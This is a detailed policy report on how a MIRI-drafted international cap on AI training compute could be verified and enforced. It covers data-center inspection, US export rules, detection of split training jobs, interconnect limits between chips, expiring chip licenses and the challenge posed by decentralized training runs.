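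A large site could finish an illegal training run in less time than that, so the draft also requires continuous monitoring on site, which may include resident inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector present. The IAEA supplements its inspectors with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

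The draft asks governments to avoid housing AI chips with other computers, except for equipment the chips need. Inspectors would find it harder to tell what each machine was doing in a mixed building. But existing data centers often mix the two, and Scher and colleagues concede that separating them may cost more than monitoring them together. A government could reasonably require separation only in new buildings.

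Armed forces and intelligence agencies also have data centers above the limit and may refuse to admit foreign inspectors. For these sites, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that treating them differently could make the agreement look unfair. The different treatment would also give a government an obvious place to cheat.

### Proof of what the chips are doing

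An operator would have to account for all the time its chips spend working. The draft lists several ways to check, including cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and the operator's own declaration of each job. Inspectors could rerun some declared jobs and compare the results. A match suggests that the operator described that job honestly, but doesn't rule out undeclared jobs. Power measurements can help detect those by revealing that supposedly idle chips are busy.

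Small gaps in an operator's account of its chip use matter at a large data center. A site with 10,000 H100s has 240,000 chip-hours available each day. If the operator could not explain 5 percent of them, the unexplained time would allow 4.3 × 10²² FLOP per day at the speed MIRI assumes, more than four times the threshold at which a training run needs approval. A single hidden run using that time every day would reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks.

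The technical body could also limit the speed of the connections between the chips, reduce their processing speed, or restrict the number formats they can use. A site that only did scientific simulations in 64-bit arithmetic, for example, might have to give up the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that AI training relies on. If inspectors still could not tell whether a site was obeying the rules, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

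These checks are meant to detect training. Scher and colleagues think it would be much harder to tell whether someone was using an existing model for dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. They considered this gap tolerable in August 2025 because models at the time did not seem capable enough to help much. That assumption becomes weaker the longer governments wait to adopt such an agreement.

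### Approved training and exempt uses

Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need the inspectors' written approval, and the technical body could reject the run if the body's staff had too little access to the data. The body would approve some small changes in advance so the developer would not have to stop and ask each time. It could also request copies of the model during and after training, and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

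The draft lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe. For these activities, the body could give runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP a presumption of approval, which might suit a hospital group training a model to read scans. It could also authorize a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, for example by a developer of self-driving cars.

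A model's stated purpose is weak evidence of what it can do. A "medical" model trained on most of the internet would be a general model that could also answer medical questions. Inspectors could often tell specialized models from general ones by their training data, but they would need clear rules about how much general material the data for an exempt model could include.

### American rules for data centers abroad

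The United States adopted something close to a licensing system for data centers in October 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its validated end-user program to them. A validated end user is a foreign buyer that the government has approved in advance, so exporters can ship to it without a license for each shipment. According to the Federal Register, an applicant had to list its current and potential customers, describe its security and network, and explain how much computing power each use required. Its national government also had to give assurances about safe use.

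Approved data centers had to report every six months on their chip inventory, their customers, and how those customers used the computing power. They also had to accept on-site reviews by American officials, who could suspend or revoke the approval. The bureau expected only ten applications.

This covered much of what MIRI wants to know, but it relied on the operator's own description between reviews and set no general limit on training. Reports every six months may be enough to discover that chips have gone to the wrong country, but they would be far too slow to enforce a cap that a large site could exceed in a day.

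In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) combined approvals of this kind with limits on quantity. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains how the rule would have worked. Companies from the United States and 18 close allies could have shipped chips freely among those countries. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could have received almost none. Every other country would have had an allocation of about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027, which its government could have doubled by signing a security agreement with Washington.

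Approved companies could exceed the allocation. A company approved for a single country could build up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents there. Large firms from the United States and its allies could apply for a general approval if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled computing power in allied countries and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American firms also had to keep half of their controlled computing power in the United States.

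Small orders needed no license and did not count toward the allocation. Each customer could buy chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP this way in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. Patel and colleagues called this a loophole, since smugglers could keep buying small quantities through shell companies. The yearly reset widened the loophole, because a buyer could order 1,700 chips in December and 1,700 more in January. Under MIRI's assumptions, 1,700 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a week.

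These provisions never restricted anyone. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, along with the small-order exemption and the validated end-user program for data centers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Between those two decisions, the Commerce Department drafted the worldwide rule that it withdrew in March 2026. The rule set tiers based on the number of chips. Capital Brief, citing Bloomberg, reported that shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get a fairly simple review. Larger clusters would need advance clearance and might be subject to visits from American officials. If one company wanted more than 200,000 GB300s in a single country, that country's government would have to make security commitments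 and invest in American AI.

The draft also contained something close to a cluster limit. Buyers could qualify for an exemption only if they ran software that stopped the chips from being linked into large clusters, according to a Reuters report relayed by TrendForce.

The current rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It has one main threshold instead of tiers. Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s, to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another restricted country. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt from that requirement, but the exports still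 have to be reported.

The table converts each threshold into H100-equivalents by TPP, counting a GB300 as 3.8.

| Rule | Threshold in H100-equivalents | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated end-user program for data centers, 2024 | No fixed number | Prior approval, half-yearly reports, on-site reviews | Rescinded |
| AI Diffusion Rule, small orders | Up to 1,700 per customer per year | Notice to the government | Never enforced, rescinded |
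| AI Diffusion Rule, approval for one country | Up to 320,000 | Security standards, reports, customer lists | Never enforced, rescinded |
| Draft of March 2026 | Tiers at about 3,800 and 760,000 | Simple review, then prior clearance, then commitments by the host government | Withdrawn |
| Rule of November 2026 | More than 758 for customers from restricted countries | Export license | In force, open to comments until January 19, 2027 |

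All of these are export rules, so none requires a license for a data center in the United States.

### Cloud customers

The November rule counts the computing power a data center provides to certain customers, whatever the size of the site. An operator with 100,000 chips may not need a license if it has no customers from restricted countries, while a much smaller site that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese firm does need one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the count includes access through intermediaries and combines linked data centers that share resources or workloads. The rule can also cover previously installed chips if the operator later starts renting them to such customers.

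Exporters must keep records of how the data center checks its customers' ownership. If the operator will not provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators that already serve customers from restricted countries have 90 days to get a license. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

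The threshold is too high to support MIRI's cap. At MIRI's assumed speed, 758 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. They would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would work reasonably well with a cap of that size.

Cloud access is in some ways easier to control than ownership. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, observe that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government has little control over a chip after export. Providers already measure each customer's use for billing. Heim and Egan recommend identity checks for customers whose training exceeds 10²⁶ operations, and twice-yearly figures on how much computing power each region rents below that level.

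They also wanted providers to watch for customers who stayed just under the threshold at each of several companies. Providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. This would protect most customers' privacy and reduce the risk that rival providers would use the exchange to coordinate prices.

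### Detecting a divided job

Under the MIRI draft, a customer could rent 1,000 H100s at a licensed site for less than three hours and stay below 10²² FLOP, the threshold for requiring approval. A hundred such sessions, each continuing from the weights saved in the last, would reach the training cap in 12 days of computing. The draft's definition of a training run does not explicitly combine successive runs on the same model. A final text should combine them, but inspectors would still have to discover that the sessions trained the same model.

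Seferis and Fist (2026) consider this problem in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. Compute structuring means splitting or altering AI jobs to avoid regulation, much as people split cash deposits. A developer might run the parts one after another, as in the example, or at the same time through several accounts or providers. The developer might also disguise training as another job, such as a weather simulation.

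The method starts with records of each job's total operations, its speed, and the bandwidth between servers. It classifies a job as training if all three exceed set thresholds, and as possible training if any of them does. A second procedure adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that run one after another, and jobs that run at the same time if they exchange more than a certain amount of data. If the combined operations or speed are too high, inspectors investigate.

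Developers cannot easily defeat this method by disguising a job, because they can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs. To catch training runs split into smaller jobs, the threshold for examining each job must be well below the legal one. Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs of 10²⁴ operations or more if the law applies at 10²⁶.

The case for the method is based on reasoning about possible evasions, without a test on real cloud records. The method depends on several assumptions, including that fewer than ten providers can handle the largest training runs, that all of them share data with a central body, and that identity checks work. The identity checks are particularly important because the method examines one customer at a time. Ten people renting chips for the same developer would look like ten small customers unless the checks revealed the connection.

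Seferis and Fist identify only one failure, training in which the separate parts exchange almost no data. They consider such training unproven for the largest models, but say detection would be even harder if a developer could use many small jobs instead of a few large ones.

Seferis and Fist's method would also work less well with MIRI's cap than with the larger runs they had in mind. They would set the speed threshold so that a forbidden run staying below it would take at least three or four years. For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, that means flagging any rental of more than about 8 to 11 H100s. They accept false alarms because they expect only a few companies to train the largest models, but a threshold this low would flag many ordinary customers. Licensed sites would need a quick way to clear those customers, or inspectors would soon have more alerts than they could investigate.

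### Objections to licensing

Licensing could strengthen the companies that already own most of the chips. Patel and colleagues described the AI Diffusion Rule as "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those companies already met its geographic conditions, while foreign competitors faced national allocations that a single cluster of 20,000 Nvidia GB200s could use up. An applicant for approval also had to satisfy 19 certification and policy requirements and get four government departments to agree, which is much easier for a company with a large legal staff. Since the rule never took effect, nobody knows how much business would have moved to the big firms.

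Scher and colleagues respond to a related fear that their agreement would help authoritarian governments. They argue that without it, a private company would probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They also propose safeguards such as shared international control and narrowly defined powers. This is a serious answer to people who expect superintelligence soon, but it does not address the market power of licensed cloud companies. A government could reduce that power by requiring licensed sites to accept outside customers and their chips on equal terms, but Articles IV to VII of the draft do not require this.

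Inspectors could also learn trade secrets. Under the draft, officials from a rival country would see a developer's code and training data, and the technical body could obtain the finished model. The draft requires supervised access and a log of who has seen the data, and it bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from the site. These precautions would prevent wholesale copying, but an inspector could still remember a useful technique. The restriction to approved methods reduces that risk, since a large run could not use a secret new algorithm. The technical body's copies of models would be a greater danger, because anyone who stole one could run it immediately.

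Heim and Egan argue that having cloud providers report only how much computing customers use would not reduce customers' privacy, because providers already collect those figures for billing. Checking what customers are doing is more intrusive. Patel and colleagues thought the AI Diffusion Rule would have made confidential computing effectively illegal on large clusters, because cloud companies would have had to make sure that nobody was using those clusters to train advanced models for China.

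The most serious objection is that a licensed site could break the cap quickly if its government expelled the inspectors. At the speed MIRI assumes, 100,000 H100s would take 17 minutes to reach the limit on further training of an older model and 2.8 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues accept that keeping chips shortens the time other countries have to respond. They rely on strong verification and governments' willingness to act, and note that concentrated chips are easier to disable. Their draft also allows limits on annual chip production, so that no country can build up a large surplus before leaving.

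Developers have already trained many models beyond the cap, so exceeding it would not immediately produce a superintelligence. The same 100,000 chips would need about 58 days to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest existing runs. Other countries might therefore have weeks to respond if algorithms had not improved much and the violator had only one such site. If the violator had ten sites working together efficiently, other countries would have less than six days.

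## Restricting the connections between chips

A data center with 10,000 H100s could reach MIRI's training cap in 1.2 days if all the chips worked on one model. If the owner split them into 625 groups of 16 that could not work together, each group would need two years. Some researchers therefore propose leaving the chips in one building and restricting the links between them. The site could still serve millions of users, because each group can run its own copy of a model.

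The MIRI draft counts all the chips at a site together. A law restricting the connections between chips would instead have to count each group on its own, and its protection would depend on keeping the groups separate.

### Fixed Sets

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, credit the idea to Kulp and colleagues (2024) at the research institute RAND, who called it a Fixed Set. A Fixed Set is a small group of chips that have fast links to each other but are hard to network with other chips. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests that the US government could require exporters to sell chips in such sets.

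One way to build a Fixed Set is to have each chip enforce a list of permitted connections, as Aguirre proposes. But a group of chips that serves users needs an outside connection to receive their questions. Training data could use the same connection, so it also needs a speed limit.

### Licenses that expire

Offline licensing is a different kind of control, in which a chip stops working unless it has a current license from a regulator. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) suggests building it around a security module, a protected part of the chip that checks for a periodically renewed key. Some companies already sell hardware with such licenses. The regulator could issue each license as a small, digitally signed file that names the chip and the expiry date. Someone could carry the file to the chip on a memory stick, so licensing would also work at hospitals and military sites that keep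 their computers off the internet.

A license could also expire after a set number of operations, as Aguirre suggests in *Keep the Future Human*. This would give the regulator a record of total computation, which a limit on connections can't provide. At the speed MIRI assumes, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes 384 chip-months, whether 16 H100s run for two years or 384 run for one month. If each license covered one chip for one month, a violator would need 384 licenses.

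Licensing is a weak way to detect forbidden training because lawful users need licenses too. A site running 10,000 chips for its customers would renew 10,000 licenses a month, and the regulator could not tell from these whether a few hundred of the chips were training a forbidden model. Licensing is more useful as a penalty, since the regulator could refuse to renew the licenses of an owner who, for example, smuggled chips or turned inspectors away. It would also let whoever issues the licenses shut down any data center. With shorter licenses, the penalty takes effect sooner, but there is less time to fix a mistake.

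### The traffic between groups

Limiting connections could separate training from inference because the two produce very different amounts of traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate both for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. In ordinary training, the groups of chips share their changes to the weights, called gradients, at every step. At two bytes per weight, the gradients take up 1.342 × 10¹² bytes. A group both sends and receives that much, and a step lasts roughly ten seconds, so the traffic is

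2 × 1.342 × 10¹² / 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

In inference, only the users' questions and the model's answers have to cross the boundary. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a token takes about two bytes. If each chip handles 10,000 tokens per second, a group of 72 chips needs

10,000 × 72 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

Sarbakysh and Moskvin round these to 10¹¹ and 10⁶, a 100,000-fold difference. They call the estimates imprecise, but even if the first were ten times too high and the second ten times too low, training would still need a thousand times as much traffic.

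The 2022 export rule also relied on connection speed, and Nvidia quickly designed around it. But that rule allowed a chip to exchange almost 600 gigabytes per second, which is plenty for training. A limit based on what inference needs would be hundreds of thousands of times lower.

### The prototype of July 2026

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each server had two Nvidia A100s, the model before the H100, and a 100 Gbit/s line connected the servers. A small program on each server reported that server's traffic every 15 seconds. Aaron Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft, supervised the project.

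| Workload | Average traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Answering text questions | About 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 KB/s |
| DiLoCo training | Almost none, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |

They proposed a limit of 1 MB/s, with an alert if more than 2 GB crossed in an hour. A hard limit of 1 MB/s would make ordinary training impractically slow. The ordinary run they compared with DiLoCo moved more than 10 terabytes, which takes about 83 minutes at 2 GB/s and nearly four months at 1 MB/s.

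The result also shows that MIRI's bandwidth threshold of 25 Gbit/s would restrict little by itself. Ordinary training in the test used 16 to 24 Gbit/s, which is below the threshold, so only MIRI's other two conditions would cover a larger cluster of this kind.

DiLoCo is a method in which groups of chips train separately and exchange updates only occasionally. In the test, they exchanged updates every 500 steps, which reduced total traffic to about 100 GB. The monitor still detected the run because each exchange made traffic spike far above 1 MB/s.

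However, this run would be easier to detect than to prevent. Transferring 100 GB takes 28 hours at a steady 1 MB/s, and staying under 2 GB an hour would extend that to 50. Sarbakysh and Moskvin are not very worried about violators who train for longer, because they expect reasonable limits to slow training roughly a hundredfold. This run would have been slowed by a factor of about 20 to 36, if it otherwise took as long as the ordinary one. Faster chips would be slowed more, because they would finish the work between exchanges sooner but wait just as long for the data.

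The inference tests also used light loads. The image generator received only one request every two seconds and came close to the limit, so a busier service might exceed it. And 1 MB/s is less than the 1.4 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate for a group of 72 chips. A workable rule would have to base the limit on the size of the group and the kind of service it runs.

Four chips are too few to show how a real data center would behave. The servers had much slower internal links than modern training clusters, and the tests did not cover experiments or non-AI work such as weather simulation. The most serious weakness is that the monitoring software ran on machines controlled by the party it was supposed to check. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" and think an average developer could hide violations from it. The software also monitored only the main network connection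 and the links inside each server, so it would have missed traffic through a second network card.

### How large the groups can be

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* applies the idea to full-size data centers. The company would divide the chips into pods of 72 Nvidia GB200s, each filling one rack, and limit every pod's outside connection to 1 Gbit/s, or 125 MB/s. It calculates that a pod handling only text would receive at most 5 or 6 MB/s, while one handling many images might receive 60 MB/s. Users' requests would go to pods at random, making it hard for pods to pass training work to each other.

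Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times larger than today's largest would take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long, under these restrictions as it would without them. One reason is that training would need the combined memory of 36 to 71 pods, so data would constantly have to cross the slow connections between them. These figures need independent checking, because an AI system produced the analysis and nobody has yet built the design or tried to defeat it.

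Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to models larger than any in use today, and MIRI's cap is meant to stop much smaller runs. At the speed Lucid Computing assumes, one pod with no outside connection would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 40 days, or in less than three months at half that speed.

Several pods could also work together if they exchanged updates rarely. Let G be the data that each group sends in one exchange, B the speed limit on its connection, and t the computing time between exchanges. If the chips wait while the data moves, training takes longer by a factor of

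1 + G / (B × t)

The table applies this to the 671-billion-weight model, with the same gradients and ten-second steps as before. It assumes each group can hold everything needed to train the whole model.

| Limit on each group's connection | Slowdown with an exchange at every step | Slowdown with an exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 134,000 times | 269 times |
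| 125 MB/s (Lucid Computing) | 1,075 times | 3.1 times |
| 3,125 MB/s (25 Gbit/s, MIRI's threshold) | 44 times | 1.09 times |

All three limits badly slow ordinary training, but only the strictest does much to slow training in which chips rarely exchange updates. The calculation leaves out any loss of quality from exchanging updates so rarely, which would help the regulator, and any compression of the updates, which would help the violator.

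Smaller groups give better protection because they have less memory. Training takes roughly 8 to 16 bytes of memory per weight, so the 671-billion-weight model needs 5 to 11 terabytes. A pod of 72 GB200s has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, but 16 H100s have only 1.28 terabytes, so a group of 16 would have to exchange data with other groups within every step to train the model.

But memory also limits what a small group of chips can run. At one byte per weight, the 671-billion-weight model would fit on 16 H100s. A model with 6 trillion weights, Lucid Computing's estimate for one of today's leading models, would need at least 75. If a government adopted MIRI's cap but still wanted people to use the largest existing models, it would have to permit groups of chips large enough to exceed the cap on their own, and find another way to check how they were used.

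Operators would also have to change how they work, because under Lucid Computing's design a pod could only answer requests. If a model needed to search the web or run a program, a machine outside the pod would have to do it and send back the result. The company thinks ordinary text services could adapt fairly easily, but expects much more disruption for researchers who customize models or debug software directly on the chips.

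### Reinforcement learning and other gaps

Limits on connections work best against pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Most of the computation is inference, used to produce the answers, so the traffic may not look like training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that developers might still do reinforcement learning at close to normal efficiency even if inspectors allowed only inference at the monitored sites.

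The main obstacle for such a developer would be sending the updated weights back to the groups that produce the answers. At one byte per weight, the 671-billion-weight model would take almost eight days to load at 1 MB/s, or about 90 minutes at 125 MB/s. But lawful operators also have to load models, and in the prototype, loading one exceeded the limit every time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, or loading every model through a server that the inspectors trust. Bursts would let a developer send the updated weights that reinforcement learning requires. The trusted server would be much safer, because inspectors could refuse weights that had changed since the last approved version.

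Developers can also customize a model by training a small set of additional weights, which produces much less traffic than training all of the model's weights. Limits on outside connections also don't affect training that fits within a single group. A group of 16 H100s can do any training up to MIRI's lower cap on further training of existing models.

### Chips already sold

Inspectors can restrict the links between existing chips without altering the chips, by removing fast cables or putting a limiting device on each server's connection. In 2026 Amodo Design, an engineering company, built a prototype that uses data processing units, which are programmable network cards, to limit the connection of each tray, the drawer in a rack that holds a few chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the prototype worked but give no measurements. Such a device is harder to defeat than software on the owner's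 servers, provided the owner can't reprogram it or run a cable around it. Lucid Computing proposes guarding against hidden connections with cameras, special enclosures and spot checks. It would also have someone open every machine at least once to look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones.

Inspectors could also record what crosses the connection with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic and stores a short fingerprint of it for use when they rerun jobs. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests of this on a 400 Gbit/s line. A server with 32 processor cores kept up when the data came in packets of realistic size, but a data processing unit managed only about 162 Gbit/s. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a version for rivals who cannot agree on a processor they both trust.

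Recording would be far easier once a speed limit was in place. Lucid Computing's limit is 1 Gbit/s, so even the slower device in Amodo Design's test would have ample capacity. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* also favors starting with a demonstration at an existing site that does only inference. It warns that nobody yet knows whether manufacturers could produce enough secure taps in time.

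Estimates of when these controls could be ready depend on how much tampering they must withstand. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think an engineering team could install simple software monitors in a couple of person-weeks. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that a firmware update could enable existing chips with certain fairly common security features to support offline licensing within a year. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* warns that secure versions of some mechanisms may take years of research and recommends staggered deadlines.

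A treaty between rivals would need the most secure versions of these controls. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes that AI chips include mechanisms that anyone could audit and that would resist tampering even by governments. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for controls at about that level. Until then, limits on connections would depend mainly on inspectors guarding the equipment.

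Inspectors can't put a limiter on a connection they don't know about, so limiters are much more useful at declared data centers than anywhere else. Even if every declared site used Fixed Sets, a government would still need to limit how many chips people may keep outside those sites.

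## Training spread over many small sites

Cluster limits rest on the assumption that a large training run needs many chips with fast links between them. Researchers have spent several years reducing that need, mostly for reasons unrelated to evading rules. Large companies want to combine data centers because no single place can supply enough electricity, and smaller groups want to pool their chips to compete with those companies.

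### Training with rare exchanges

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long ordinary training, with an exchange at every step, would take over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s). For a model with 671 billion weights, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

Low-communication training replaces most of these exchanges with local work. Each site starts with a copy of the same model and its own share of the data. It trains alone for many steps, called local steps, and then works out how far its weights have moved. The sites average these movements, apply the average to the shared model, and begin another round from the result. If θ is the shared model at the start of a round and θᵣ is site r's copy after its local steps, then

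new model = θ − α × average of (θ − θᵣ)

where α sets the size of the update. When α is 1, the new model is simply the average of all the sites' copies.

The original DiLoCo experiments used up to 500 local steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of up to 500. Sites can reduce the traffic further by sending only the largest changes, rounding them to a few bits, and saving whatever they left out for a later round.

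Averaging copies that trained separately gives a worse model than training in one place, because the copies drift apart. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight reduces quality about as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single cluster to reach the same quality. Exchanging updates less often can also reduce quality more than the first experiments suggested. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights over slow connections. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 100 raised the share of time the chips were busy from 36 to 85 percent, but it also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 18.7 to 28.2.

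So the technique reduces communication but, if anything, increases the computation needed. Kryś, Sharma and Egan emphasize this in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) and conclude that controls on the quantity of chips, such as export controls, remain relevant. But a government that has found no large cluster can no longer assume that nobody is doing a large training run.

### What developers have trained in public

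Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" when one organization runs it across several of its own sites, and "decentralized" when a community pools its chips with nobody in charge. The largest companies already do distributed training. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between neighboring data center buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI also outlines a possible run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. Each site would draw at least 300 megawatts, so inspectors could easily find them.

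Training over the ordinary internet is a bigger problem for a chip limit. The table lists the main public runs, with xAI's Grok 4 for comparison. The totals for Consilience and Orion-100B use the usual approximation of six training FLOP per weight per token.

| Run | Weights | Tokens of training data | Total FLOP | Compared with MIRI's cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 6% |
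| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 29% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 48% |
| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos, 2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 0.07% |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025), in large data centers | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times |

Covenant-72B is the most important of these. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants contributed, with an average of 17 in any round. Anyone could join or leave, and an automatic scoring system rejected poor or dishonest work. Participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold, so their chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time. The paper's figures imply about 80 days of training. At that pace, the same network would have reached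 MIRI's cap in about five and a half months.

Covenant-72B also performed better than earlier models trained across many sites. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which guessing scores 25 percent, it scored 67.1 percent, compared with 32.7 for INTELLECT-1 and 24.2 for Consilience. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained conventionally and released in 2023, scored 65.6. Covenant-72B did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several other tests, though it was trained on only about half as much data. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024. Training it took about a thousandth of the computation used for Grok 4.

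None of this proves that someone could exceed MIRI's training cap using only sites below its chip limit. Each Covenant participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so every site would have been large enough to require registration. INTELLECT-1 is a closer test because its participants had eight H100s each, but its training compute was far below the cap.

Macrocosmos instead divided the model itself when training Orion-100B, so that each participant held only a small part. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that 48 single chips trained it about 65 percent as fast as they would have in one data center. This is the developer's own account of a two-day demonstration, which the company stopped because of the cost. The demonstration shows that the system can run, but not that it can produce a good model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter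 Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a larger model on the network behind Covenant-72B, but an announcement is not evidence that training works at that size.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining, because each site can generate answers separately. INTELLECT-2, another Prime Intellect project, used more than 800 machines to further train an existing model with 32 billion weights. Kryś and colleagues note that the resulting model seems to have been worse than the original, though the cause may have been the training method rather than the distance between the chips.

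### Whether this defeats limits on computing

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in autumn 2024 that limits based on computation would probably be ineffective for anything beyond a temporary need. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he points out that a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers as computing gets cheaper, while a rising one misses small models that have become as capable as older large ones. If cloud companies must identify only customers above a certain size, developers can also avoid identification by splitting their training into pieces below that size. Ball also fears that attempts to control AI development will drive much of it out of sight, as in the war on drugs.

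He thought it unlikely that millions of people would ever train a model on their personal machines, and he did not know whether developers could combine chips with different owners. Developers have since done the latter to train Covenant-72B.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, consider such fears overstated. They told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, that only about a dozen companies own enough chips for the most advanced models, however many sites they use. Governments could track those companies' purchases, and cloud providers already know who rents large amounts of computing. The article adds that anyone using many small sites would have to lay fiber between them, which would be conspicuous. That last argument is weaker now, since Covenant's participants used ordinary internet connections. The article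 also warns that a shift toward reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder.

Epoch AI's position is between these two. It considers training at the scale of today's largest models technically feasible over the internet, but doubts that the groups attempting it will gather enough chips this decade. Public runs of this kind have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest conventional runs have grown fivefold a year. If both trends held, the public runs would catch up after about five and a half years, but Epoch AI expects their growth to run into limits before long. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak, enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Judging by the Bitcoin network, which has about $30 billion of equipment, the ceiling could be higher, at around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

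Much of the disagreement depends on how high the cap is. If the law only restricted runs larger than Grok 4's, the dozen companies Heim and Pilz have in mind would be nearly the only ones able to break it. But far more than a dozen organizations own a thousand H100s, which can reach MIRI's lower cap in 12 days at the 8-bit speed MIRI assumes, or in about a month with 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization. A network as fast as Folding@home could reach that cap in five days if its machines were as good at training as at simulating proteins, which Kryś and colleagues doubt. Epoch AI's forecast is also about volunteers and start-ups, so it is little guide to a government or a rich company that turned to small sites because a treaty had closed off the large ones.

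### Rahman's estimate

Rahman simulated evading MIRI's limit by spreading hardware over sites that each stay below it, and found that training could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP for about $1.6 million, 10²⁵ FLOP for about $31 million, and 10²⁶ FLOP for about $3.8 billion.

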